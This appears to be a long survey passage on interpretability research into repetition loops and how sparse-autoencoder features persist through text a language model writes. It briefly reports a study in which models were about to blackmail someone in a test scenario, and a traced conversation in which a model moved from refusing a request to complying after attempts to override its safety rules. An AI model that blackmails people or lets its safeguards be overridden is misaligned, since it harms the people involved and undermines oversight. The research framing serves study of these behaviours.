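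Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens, which can reduce the exit probability to exactly zero. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. If p is 0.9, a loop token with probability 0.95 is the only one kept, so the loop in the first example never ends. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves that, for any p between one half and 1, a position locks, meaning its exit probability is zero, exactly when the loop token's probability is at least p. A position never locks under sampling that only changes the temperature.

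How long a loop lasts is separate from how often a model enters one. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a long repetitive run by R × ρ^ℓ, where R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps required. When ℓ is 60, lowering ρ from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts ρ^ℓ from 4.6% to 0.2%, whereas halving R only halves the bound. The bound applies to a single visit, so a text that leaves a loop and enters it again has another chance of a long run. The paper also shows that ρ depends on how the tokens kept by top-p divide between those that continue the loop and those that leave it. Making the discarded tokens more likely therefore lowers ρ only if some of them enter the kept set.

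*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) starts by modeling text as a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A fixed matrix B holds the probability of each word after each other word, so the chance of leaving a loop is the same on every pass. The diagonal of Bᵏ gives the chance of being back at a word after k steps. The paper attributes repetition to "high inflow" words, which many other words predict strongly, because the text easily returns to them. But B holds probabilities rather than the effects of one word on another, so a word can return often just because it is common.

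Fu and colleagues extend the result to models with longer memory by adding small random changes to B at each step. These changes are independent and average zero. A loop that gets stronger with every cycle violates both conditions, because the changes keep going in the same direction.

### Run length when each cycle strengthens the next

Measured loops often get stronger, because each repetition of a passage adds another copy to the text and makes the model more likely to repeat the passage again.

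Suppose the exit probability is 0.3 in the first cycle and halves each time. The probability of never leaving is:

0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × … ≈ 0.51

About 30% of runs end in the first cycle, another 10% or so in the second, and hardly any after the fifth. About 51% never end. If the probability of ending stayed at 0.3 per cycle, only 3% of runs would last more than ten cycles.

Some runs last forever exactly when the exit probabilities of successive cycles add up to a finite number, as long as none of them is 1. Chen and Wang prove this for repetition loops. The condition is a sum because the logarithm of the survival probability is a sum of terms ln(1 − e), where e is the exit probability in each cycle, and for small e each term is close to −e. In the halving example, the exit probabilities add up to 0.6, so some runs never end. A falling exit probability does not guarantee this. If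 the exit probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the chance of surviving N cycles is 1/(N + 1), which shrinks to zero, so every run eventually ends. If they are instead the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of all runs never end.

Farid relates the growth of the logit gap to whether a run ends. If the gap grows by a fixed amount per cycle, some runs never end, whatever the temperature. For example, a gap that grows by about 0.69 per cycle halves the exit probability each cycle at a temperature of 1. If the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of cycles, endless runs occur only below a certain temperature. If the gap levels off, every run eventually ends, though it can take a very long time.

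Real loops seem to level off. Farid fitted these three growth laws to loops in GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, and the one that levels off fitted best in 47 of 73 cases. Logits are bounded in practice, so the gap could not grow forever. Chen and Wang fed eleven newer models up to 200 copies of the same sentence. At the end, the typical chance of leaving the loop per copy was still above zero, ranging from about 1 in 10 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,300 in Qwen3-8B.

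In practice, a loop that can end may still run until the token limit, just as an endless one would. At a temperature of 0.6 with no tokens discarded, no position can lock. Chen and Wang sampled 360 answers from Qwen3-4B under these conditions, for structured tasks such as JSON and tables, and 53 of them looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit. A temperature that looks too low in a short test may be high enough in a long one, because the loop has more chances to end. In Farid's calculations, the temperature at which a typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles.

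Run lengths alone cannot prove that loops get stronger. Suppose half the loops in a sample have a constant exit probability of 0.5 per cycle and the other half 0.01. The average among the remaining loops starts at about 0.26 and falls towards 0.01 as the weak loops end, even though no individual loop has changed. Distinguishing this effect from real strengthening requires tracking the exit probability within the same loop.

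One forward pass over the repeated text gives the probability that a verbatim loop continues at each step, because the text is fixed for as long as the loop lasts. In one of Chen and Wang's checks, this method predicted a survival probability of 0.786, and sampling gave 0.789. When many different tokens can continue a loop between features, each one leads to a different text, so the analyst has to sample continuations and estimate the exit probability from them.

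### What other models of feedback leave out

Whether a loop can last forever depends on how much text the model can read. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats each text that fits in a finite context window as a state of a Markov chain. It proves that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, a fixed long-run share of time for each state, so no loop can last forever. This is compatible with the halving example, which assumes that the text can grow without limit. Once copies of a loop fill a finite window, another copy doesn't change what the model reads, so the exit probability stops falling.

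In *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024) show that a simplified attention layer can strengthen its own tendencies. The layer samples each next token in proportion to the token's probability under a fixed Markov chain multiplied by its frequency in the text so far. Suppose the chain makes A twice as likely as B, and the text contains three As and one B. The probability of B is then 1/7, and after each further A it falls to 1/9, 1/11 and so on. These fractions add up to infinity, so B always returns eventually, but more and more rarely. Ildiz and colleagues call this winner-takes-all behaviour and offer it as an explanation for repetitive text. Their layer has no MLP and can only write tokens that already appear in the text, so it models copying, not features that activate one another.

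Other work removes the sampled token or the accumulated text. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed models the probability-weighted average of all token vectors instead of one sampled token. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new vector replaced the previous one. Depending on temperature and steering, the models settled into repeating loops or behaved chaotically, with tiny differences growing from step to step. Such growth is possible because the state is continuous. An on/off feature cannot amplify its own influence this way because its one-step effect is at most 1. Jones notes that ordinary sampling with a growing text is a different system.

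*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies repeated rewriting, where a model receives only a fixed instruction and its previous output. With greedy decoding, the texts usually reach a fixed point or a short cycle, but nothing accumulates that could make the next cycle more likely. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that attractors are harder to establish in language models than in systems whose internal state changes by a known rule, because observations are filtered through text and sampling. None of these models tracks features, so they can show how long a loop would last but not which features sustain it.

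## Following features through a generated text in large models

To measure a loop, an analyst first needs a record of which features were active at which token. An analyst can easily get one from a large model by letting it write a text, running it again over the finished text, and storing the SAE features at every position. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) explains that an activation vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, whether the model reads them all in one pass or writes them one at a time. The second run therefore gives the same activations as the first, apart from rounding. The stored features form a table with a row for each feature and a column for each token.

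In a simple loop, such as the capitals and underscores of ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, two rows of this table should be active in alternating columns. Deep models complicate this because a feature's influence can also persist through the attention cache, and different kinds of SAE produce different tables. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averaging activations over generated tokens gave representations a structure that averaging over prompt tokens did not, so an SAE trained on existing documents may also fit a model's own output less well.

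### What different autoencoders show

An ordinary SAE encodes each token without reference to its neighbours. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this leaves out. They projected the activation vector onto a feature's direction and followed the projection for τ tokens after the feature had been active:

R(τ) = (average projection τ tokens later − overall average) / (average projection while active − overall average)

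R is 1 when the signal is as strong as when the feature was active, and 0 when it has returned to its usual level. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, R fell more slowly in real documents than in a control text made of sentences from unrelated documents. Some of the signal therefore remains after the feature's SAE activation drops to zero. In the table, the capitals feature may seem to switch off at each underscore and on again afterwards, even though a weaker signal lasted throughout and the underscore did not have to restart it.

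Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the assumption that meaning changes slowly along a text while grammar changes quickly. They reserved 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which must reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can alone. The other 80% fit what is left over. An extra loss term applies only to the high-level features:

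L = −log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

Here zₜ is the list of high-level activations at token t, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the preceding tokens in all samples of a training batch. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar high-level features and tokens from different samples do not. The full objective adds a mirrored version of this term.

In Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness as the largest change in each feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation vector. High-level features in their Temporal SAE scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for an SAE with the same split but without the temporal loss, and both SAEs explained 75% of the variance. The result is less certain in Pythia-160M, where Bhalla and colleagues reported 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level ones, but Luo and colleagues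 trained their own Temporal SAEs and found 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones.

The extra loss discourages high-level features from alternating. Training would probably push the capitals and underscore features into the low-level group and fill the high-level group with something broader, such as "name of a constant". An analyst looking only at the high-level group would see one steady feature, which would look the same whether a loop or the prompt sustained it. The alternation should still be visible in the low-level group because, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out, Temporal SAEs also learn to reproduce individual tokens. Slower cycles can appear even among the high-level features. In one multiple-choice biology question, Bhalla and colleagues saw features rise and fall with each answer option. The question came from an exam dataset, so the model had not generated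 the cycle.

Persistent SAEs, which Luo and colleagues introduced in July 2026, learn how long each feature should last. Each feature has a running state:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's activation at the current token, and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that training sets separately for each feature. The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the states. In Gemma 2 2B, the reconstruction explained 73% of the variance, the same as an ordinary SAE. Most features fade quickly. The median λ in Pythia-160M was about 0.13, so a typical feature loses 87% of its state in one token. The few slow features followed the subject of the text. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the current one. The classifier scored 0.80 using only the slowest 1% of Gemma's features, compared with 0.52 using a random 1% of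 an ordinary SAE's features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A Persistent SAE shows an alternating loop clearly only when λ is small. If a feature's activation alternates between 1 and 0 from one token to the next, its state settles at 1/(1 + λ) on the active tokens and λ/(1 + λ) on the others. With λ at 0.13, these values are 0.88 and 0.12, and the alternation is obvious. With λ at 0.9, they are 0.53 and 0.47, which looks like steady activity. The running state is also a memory inside the SAE, so a high value doesn't prove that the model still represents the feature. To find when a feature becomes active again, an analyst should look at the activation aₜ instead of the state hₜ.

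Each state carries forward only its own feature's past, so a Persistent SAE cannot represent one feature following another. Luo and colleagues looked for such relations separately. For each feature, they picked as partners the eight other features whose activity within 16 tokens of it most exceeded chance. Groups of partners shared topics such as sports or clinical studies. Partners were also more active when a new document continued the old subject than when it changed the subject, a difference that lasted up to 256 tokens. In another test, on an ordinary SAE, the past activity of a feature's partners helped reconstruct later activations only slightly more than the past activity of random features did. A shared topic would explain all these results without any feature triggering another.

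Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, worked at the scale of a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. They averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a turn and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average x̄:

L = ‖x̄ − SAE(x̄)‖²

The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training data were real conversations with chatbots. Averaging captures the general character of a turn but loses the details that make it unique. When a Claude model judged which of two lists of features described a turn more fully, it chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of the comparisons that included it. When Claude had to use a list to pick the right turn out of ten, it chose correctly 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with the most strongly active features of an ordinary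 SAE.

Averaging a feature's activation over a turn also loses the order of the tokens. If two features alternate fifty times, their averages can be the same as if one were active for the first half of the turn and the other for the second. Turn-averaging therefore hides loops within a turn, but it makes a slow drift over many turns easier to follow. Der and colleagues examined a 14-turn conversation in which the model refused a request, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive text. They used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each feature contributed to later features. They traced a feature for repetitive output back to one for attempts to override safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns.

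They assembled this path by hand for a single conversation. A more basic limit is that the gradients treat the text as fixed, so they estimate how an earlier feature affects a later one through attention but leave out any effect the earlier feature had by changing what the model wrote. Der and colleagues checked the estimates by strengthening features in 300 conversations and measuring the change in later ones. The direction of the change nearly always matched the estimate, but these conversations were also already written. The graph could therefore support an explanation based on the cache, but not one based on the text channel.

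### Models that write down a changing state

The clearest evidence of a useful process that runs through written tokens comes from small models built to study it. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to update a state step by step and write down each result. Each task had 60 possible states and a rule for combining the current state with an input. In the easiest of the three tasks, the states were the numbers from 0 to 59 and the rule was addition modulo 60, so given the inputs 20, 50 and 7, the model had to write 20, 10 and 17. In the hardest, the states were the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the order of the inputs affected the result.

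The models that wrote out every state were almost perfectly accurate on all three tasks. Other transformers, which had extra computation but did not write out the states, failed on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the successful models had only learned shortcuts based on the inputs. They trained the models on inputs from part of the set of 60 and tested them on the full set. Accuracy stayed perfect, which suggests that the models also used the states they had written.

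Next, the researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the network that compute each new state. This method replaces one component's activation with its activation on a different prompt and measures how the answer changes. The MLPs mattered most, and the last MLP alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit.

Zhang and colleagues then matched individual neurons to states. Each state can arise in 60 ways, because exactly one input leads to it from each possible previous state. For each neuron, they compared the pairs of previous state and input that activated it most with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP to a state, 79.6% in the MLP before it, and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the neurons in the last MLP matched a state's 60 pairs exactly.

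The last check compared the sets of neurons that different prompts activated. The overlap between two sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was close to 1 for prompts that led to the same state and close to 0 for prompts that led to different states. Different histories that ended in the same state therefore activated almost the same neurons, as one would expect of an automaton.

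The neurons for one state make the model write that state's token, and this token and the next input activate the neurons for the next state. The model can return to an earlier state this way, but a state doesn't necessarily make its own return more likely. If the inputs are random, all 60 states are equally likely at the next step, whatever the current state. If every input is 30 in the addition task, the model should alternate between two states, partly because the input repeats. So a model can depend completely on the text it has written without the kind of positive feedback that would keep one feature active.

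Zhang and colleagues also inserted false states into the text. The model still answered almost perfectly unless the false state came immediately before the next answer, in which case accuracy fell to 0.017. Under these rules, combining the wrong state with the right input always gives a wrong answer, so this drop is expected if the model reads its current state from the last written token. The drop could also mean that the false token confused the model, so a stronger test would check whether the model wrote the exact state that the false one implied.

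After further training on texts with such errors, accuracy rose to 0.896. Zhang and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. The probes could still recover the true previous state just before the last MLP, although the text contained a false one. They suggest that the model retrieved the true state from activations stored at an earlier position. If so, the extra training gave the model a way to track the state without relying on the text, and two models that write the same correct text may track it differently.

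When the training texts skipped some states, probes could read the next three states from the activations at a single position. The neurons for a state might therefore respond before the model writes that state's token, and an observer could mistake this early computation for an effect of the text. The process also has a limited range, since models trained on sequences of up to 20 steps scored 0.99 at 20 steps, 0.24 at 24 and 0 at 30. All of these experiments used artificial tasks and individual neurons, so they don't show how often SAE features in large models form similar automata.

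### Counting characters until the next newline

Line breaking is a natural task in which a large model must track a changing quantity. Many documents have a maximum line width, and a model continuing one must decide whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

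In one example, the line width was 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum", which needed 10 more, including the space and full stop. One group of features represented the number of characters since the last newline. A typical feature in this group was active between about 35 and 55 characters. Other features, active on the newlines, represented the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads compared the two quantities to estimate how much room was left. Features near the end of the network combined this estimate with the length of the expected word and promoted a newline if the word would not fit.

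The experimenters confirmed the role of the count by replacing the part of the activations that represented 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed the model's prediction of a newline accordingly. The ten main counting features had similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, so this description depends less on the dictionary than many diagrams of feature assemblies do.

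There is good evidence that a newline resets the count. In the first layer, several attention heads attend to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head attends to the newline for a different number of tokens, and the sum of their outputs estimates the character count. When another newline appears, the heads attend to it instead, and the estimate starts again from a low value.

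An experiment with the string "@@" supports this account. In code diffs, this string can mark a new place to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. Some attention heads that normally look back to the previous newline now also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Of 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly related to code or used as separators, and they tended to draw the same heads' attention away from the newline.

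These results describe a cycle in which the count rises, the model writes a newline, and the newline resets the count. This differs from a self-exciting feature because a newline at first makes another newline less likely. If the line width is 50 characters and the model breaks the first line after 40, the next break should come at about character 90 of the text instead of 100. The newline makes the features that predict a break less active at some later positions and more active at others, so measuring only one token later would miss the cycle.

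The experiments show each part of this cycle, but not the full cycle in text the model wrote. The researchers supplied the prompts and studied predictions at particular points. They did not let the model write a newline and then follow the count through the next line.

There could be a second, slower loop. The model infers the line width from earlier lines, so if it writes a few short lines, it might infer a smaller width and keep writing short lines. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine whether the model uses the longest line so far or a recent average. Only a recent average would let the inferred width drift downwards.

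### Changes during reinforcement learning

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that reinforcement learning could adapt features to one another through generated text. The closest available study is *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). It trained Qwen models on mathematics problems with GRPO and compared easy, medium and hard problems, counting a problem as hard if the original model failed all eight attempts. To follow the features, it trained a Temporal SAE on one fully trained model and applied that SAE to checkpoints from all the training runs.

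The study scored each feature by how much more strongly it responded to words associated with reasoning than to other words, and favoured features that responded to many such words. It found 5 features whose score rose sharply only after training on easy problems, 4 only after medium problems and 35 only after hard problems. Training on hard problems often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened features for surface patterns, such as the letters that label points in geometry. Training on medium problems strengthened features for drawing conclusions and checking proofs.

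These scores may overstate how much the features are involved in reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that scored highly on similar measures. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. A feature that only detects a few words like "therefore" could score well without being involved in any reasoning.

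The study also doesn't test the conjecture. It tracks features across training checkpoints and plots some of them along individual rollouts, but it doesn't measure whether one feature activates another through a generated token. Two features could both become stronger because training strengthens each of them separately. A feature may also be more active after training because the model writes different words or because it responds differently to the same words. Running the versions of the model from before and after training on the same texts would separate these two explanations, but it wouldn't measure the link between two features.

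One of the study's training methods comes closer to the conjecture. It compares the reasoning features in each sentence with those of a reference model and gives more weight to tokens that come before large differences in the current and later sentences. When all the answers to a problem receive the same reward, it uses the activity of reasoning features as a substitute reward. The average score across five benchmarks was 38.40, compared with 36.67 for ordinary training on all the data. In principle, this method could strengthen links between words and later features, but it gives more weight to tokens that precede a large difference whether or not they caused it. The substitute reward could also favour repetitive text if the repetition kept the chosen features active.

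### What a regular order of features can show

If feature B nearly always becomes active soon after feature A in a generated text, A may have influenced B through attention instead of through the written token. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in Pythia-70M. In the phrase "the dogs that the woman sees", a feature on "dogs" marks the noun as plural, and another feature, on "sees", helps choose a plural verb to follow. Setting the first feature to its singular value without changing the words greatly altered the second.

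The order of events can also mislead when a word seems to start a change. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* found that a model's internal representation shifted at phrases about recalling something, before the text gave specific details. These phrases may have helped cause the shifts, as the study suggests, or a process already under way may have produced both.

A common statistical approach is to test whether A's past helps predict B. If so, A is said to "Granger-cause" B, after the economist Clive Granger. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes that Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, argues that this test finds only associations, not the effects of interventions. In an unmodified language model, the text so far determines every feature, so A's past adds no information to a test that includes the full text, even if A influenced which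 token the model wrote. A test that leaves out the text cannot rule out a common cause of A and B.

When a model reads source code that a programmer wrote, its features for capitals and underscores alternate just as they would if the model had generated the code, but none of its features caused any of the tokens.

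## Testing whether the written text carries the loop

When features recur in a regular order while a model writes, the written tokens may be causing the pattern. Alternatively, the model's activations may already encode a plan that the tokens only reflect. For example, if the activations already represent "rabbit" as the last word of a line, the model will generate words that lead to it. Its features will then appear in a sensible order even though the earlier words did not cause the ending.

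Experimenters can test whether the written text or a plan stored in the model's activations carries the loop by changing one and leaving the other alone. If the text carries the loop, changing a few words should break it, and removing the stored activations should make little difference. If the model is following a stored plan, it should return to that plan after a few words are changed, but write something different when the plan is removed.

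### The evidence for stored plans

In *Future Lens*, an early study, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single activation vector reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They ran GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, on texts such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", which it continues with "New York City". They copied the vector at the last word into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether that run predicted the same continuation. The best prompt was ten artificial tokens that they had trained to bring out this information. With this prompt, the run correctly predicted the token after the next one in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the preceding token.

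The 48% score is too high as a measure of what the vector holds by itself. The experimenters added "New" to the text before testing for "York", so the score measures the vector and the text together. They also tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95% where the model was most confident about its next token and 26% where it was least confident, so predictable phrases probably contributed much of the score.

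Reading a future token from a vector does not show that the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A simple classifier could predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no plan. They count something as a plan only if it causes a particular later token and shapes the words leading up to that token so that it fits.

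The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline, before the model had written any of that line. When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit". They could also inject a different planned word, such as "green". When they steered at one position at a time, only steering at the newline changed the probability of the final word, so information about the planned word must have reached the later positions from the newline through attention.

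Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Other models seem to plan less. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and it did better on larger models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a run aimed at a different rhyme, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the activations at that position.

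Hanna and Ameisen found shorter plans in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making these features five times as active made "an" more likely, while doing the same to random features did not help. When writing couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom shaped the line to suit the rhyme.

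Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of experiment into a procedure for finding planning features in Gemma-2-2B. A planning feature must meet two conditions. First, it promotes a token that the model writes later. Second, when the experimenters subtract the feature's direction at an early position and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later token changes, and the later token disappears. If a feature promotes a later token but has an effect only just before the model writes that token, Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

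When asked to sort a list of pairs by their second element, Gemma wrote a call of the form `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the comma. Suppressing that feature made the model write a closing bracket instead, and the "1" never appeared. The procedure classified 24 of 60 coding tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. On the carrot couplet, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions, since features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

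Models can also contain information about future tokens without having stored it for later use. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next from activations in Gemma 2 2B, then checked which SAE features the map relied on. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than features that mainly affected the next-token prediction. Rofin and colleagues conclude that nearby positions need similar features, so a feature that helps predict the next token also happens to be informative about later ones. This weakens the evidence from *Future Lens*, but not the evidence from the rhyming experiments, where changing the stored features changed the ending.

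### Replace a token and keep the earlier activations

The simplest test is to stop the model after a token, replace that token with a different one, and let the model continue with the cache for all earlier positions unchanged. If the feature becomes active again when expected, something before the replaced token is sustaining it. If it stays inactive, the original token was a necessary part of the loop. The experimenter should try several replacements because one may happen to activate the same feature.

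A feature that survives the replacement need not come from a plan, since the prompt or the earlier text may be sustaining it.

The same test would show how the "1" feature acted in the sorting example. Suppressing it changed the comma into a closing bracket, after which no instruction about sorting could follow, so the feature may have acted only by making the comma likely. An experimenter could suppress the feature, put the comma back by hand and let the model continue. If the "1" returned, the comma was enough; otherwise the model also needed the stored feature. Because the detection procedure requires the next token to change, a finding of planning does not show whether the feature acted only through the written text.

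*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) applies a version of this test to whole sentences. It inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B, and let them continue. For each of 50 questions, it sampled 100 answers per model without a hint and 100 with each of two kinds of hint, 45,000 in all. It measured how often an answer included an element that the model would normally mention. This rate should not change with the reasoning if the reasoning is only a commentary on a decision already made. As the title indicates, the inserted text did influence the answers.

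The effect of replacing a sentence depends on where the replacement comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other chains of reasoning had almost no effect. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning. For some targets, these sentences eliminated blackmail completely. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text they would not have written themselves. A handwritten replacement that has no effect is therefore weak evidence for a stored plan, and replacements should be sampled from the model itself.

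### Keep the text and recompute the cache

The reverse test keeps the written text the same and changes the activations. A new pass over the same text normally rebuilds the same cache, so the experimenter has to remove something that influenced the original activations, such as steering or part of the prompt.

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards legal language for 200 tokens, saves the text and then runs the model over it again without steering. Both versions have the same text, but the second has cached activations computed without steering. The experimenter then samples continuations from both versions with no further steering. If legal language is equally common in both, the words are enough to sustain it. If it falls in the second version to the level found in text generated without steering, the steered activations were sustaining it. A result in between means that both contribute.

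A fourth combination, ordinary text with a steered cache, shows the effect of the cache alone. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used it when they injected a concept into the cache of a fixed conversation.

In the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues, the closest existing test with a clean cache, the written words alone carried a hint's influence. Across the experiment's questions, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so it may have been less inclined to reconsider.

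This result bears on an argument in *What's the plan?* (2026). Models often write reasoning that justifies a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and the paper argues that they must have been considering that answer before they wrote the justification. Macar and colleagues accept that such reasoning is partly after the fact, but they prefer to call it "nudged", meaning that the hint biases many small choices and each choice influences later ones. Hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be surprising if the model adopted the suggested answer and invented reasons for it.

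The transplant does not show how much of the hint's influence bypassed the written text. Measuring that would also require sampling endings from the same partial chains with the hint left in the prompt and comparing the rates.

### Steer for a few tokens and stop

A self-sustaining loop should outlast whatever started it. An experimenter can activate a feature for, say, ten tokens, stop, and record how often the feature is active over the next few hundred. If its activity drops to the usual level at once, there is no loop in that context. If it stays high, the cause could be the steered activations from those ten tokens, which remain in the cache. Repeating the measurement with a clean cache rules this out.

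Rofin and colleagues measured the part that travels through the cache directly. They ablated a feature at one position i, left the text unchanged and compared the model's predictions with and without the ablation. For each position j, they calculated dⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. They then took the ratio:

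Q = (sum of dⱼ over all later predictions) / (d for the next token)

A feature with a high Q mainly affects later predictions, and when the text is fixed it can do so only through attention. Among the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, those with very high or very low Q were disproportionately related to code and other formal text. The HTML loop in the one-layer model could not use the cache, but an HTML feature in a larger model may depend on it heavily, so an analyst has to check whether it does.

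Strong steering can produce a false positive. In one of Nainani and colleagues' tests, it made the model write a long stream of "the". They excluded such cases because the intervention may have pushed the model into states it never normally reaches. The model would probably continue repeating such text even with a clean cache, but this would show that broken text leads to more broken text, not that the steered feature has a loop. An experimenter should use the weakest steering that works and check that the steered text still makes sense.

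### Insert a feature's favourite tokens into unrelated text

A loop requires that the tokens a feature promotes also activate it. An experimenter can test whether they do by inserting those tokens into text about something else. If the feature becomes active, the tokens are enough to activate it. If not, the feature needs more context than one token provides.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* used insertion to test the common claim that certain features represent reasoning. Researchers often look for these "reasoning features" by comparing a feature's activity on chains of reasoning and on ordinary text, but a feature that only detects certain words can pass this comparison.

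The study covered six open models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The reasoning text came from a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems and a set of general questions, and the ordinary text came from the Pile. For each combination, the study selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text, as measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

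For each feature, the study found the words and short phrases that activated it most, then inserted two or three of them into 64-token pieces of ordinary text. It put them at the start, scattered them through the text, replaced random words with them, or added them along with the words that usually come before them. If insertion caused a statistically significant increase in a feature's activity, the feature counted as token-driven when the increase was at least 0.8 standard deviations, partially token-driven when it was at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven when it was at least 0.2.

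Between 45% and 90% of the features fell into one of these three groups, depending on the combination. The lowest share came from layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics problems, where 23 of the 100 features were token-driven, 6 partially and 16 weakly, and the other 55 showed no meaningful response. In the same layer of Gemma-3-4B, 63 were token-driven and 10 showed no meaningful response. Across the 14 combinations in the main results, the share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%. The study classified each feature by its strongest response to any form of insertion, which raises these shares somewhat, especially for the weak group.

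The study ran another test on the features that did not respond. It gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of what activated a feature and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples of both kinds. Of the 248 features tested this way, Gemini judged none to be a reasoning feature and labelled 236 as false leads with high confidence. Many of them responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

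The standard was strict because a paraphrase had to leave the feature almost inactive, and a model with ten attempts can find exceptions to many patterns. According to the study, reasoning may be spread over many features, or one feature may combine a cue word with something deeper. But the results do show that a feature's label is an unreliable guide to what activates it.

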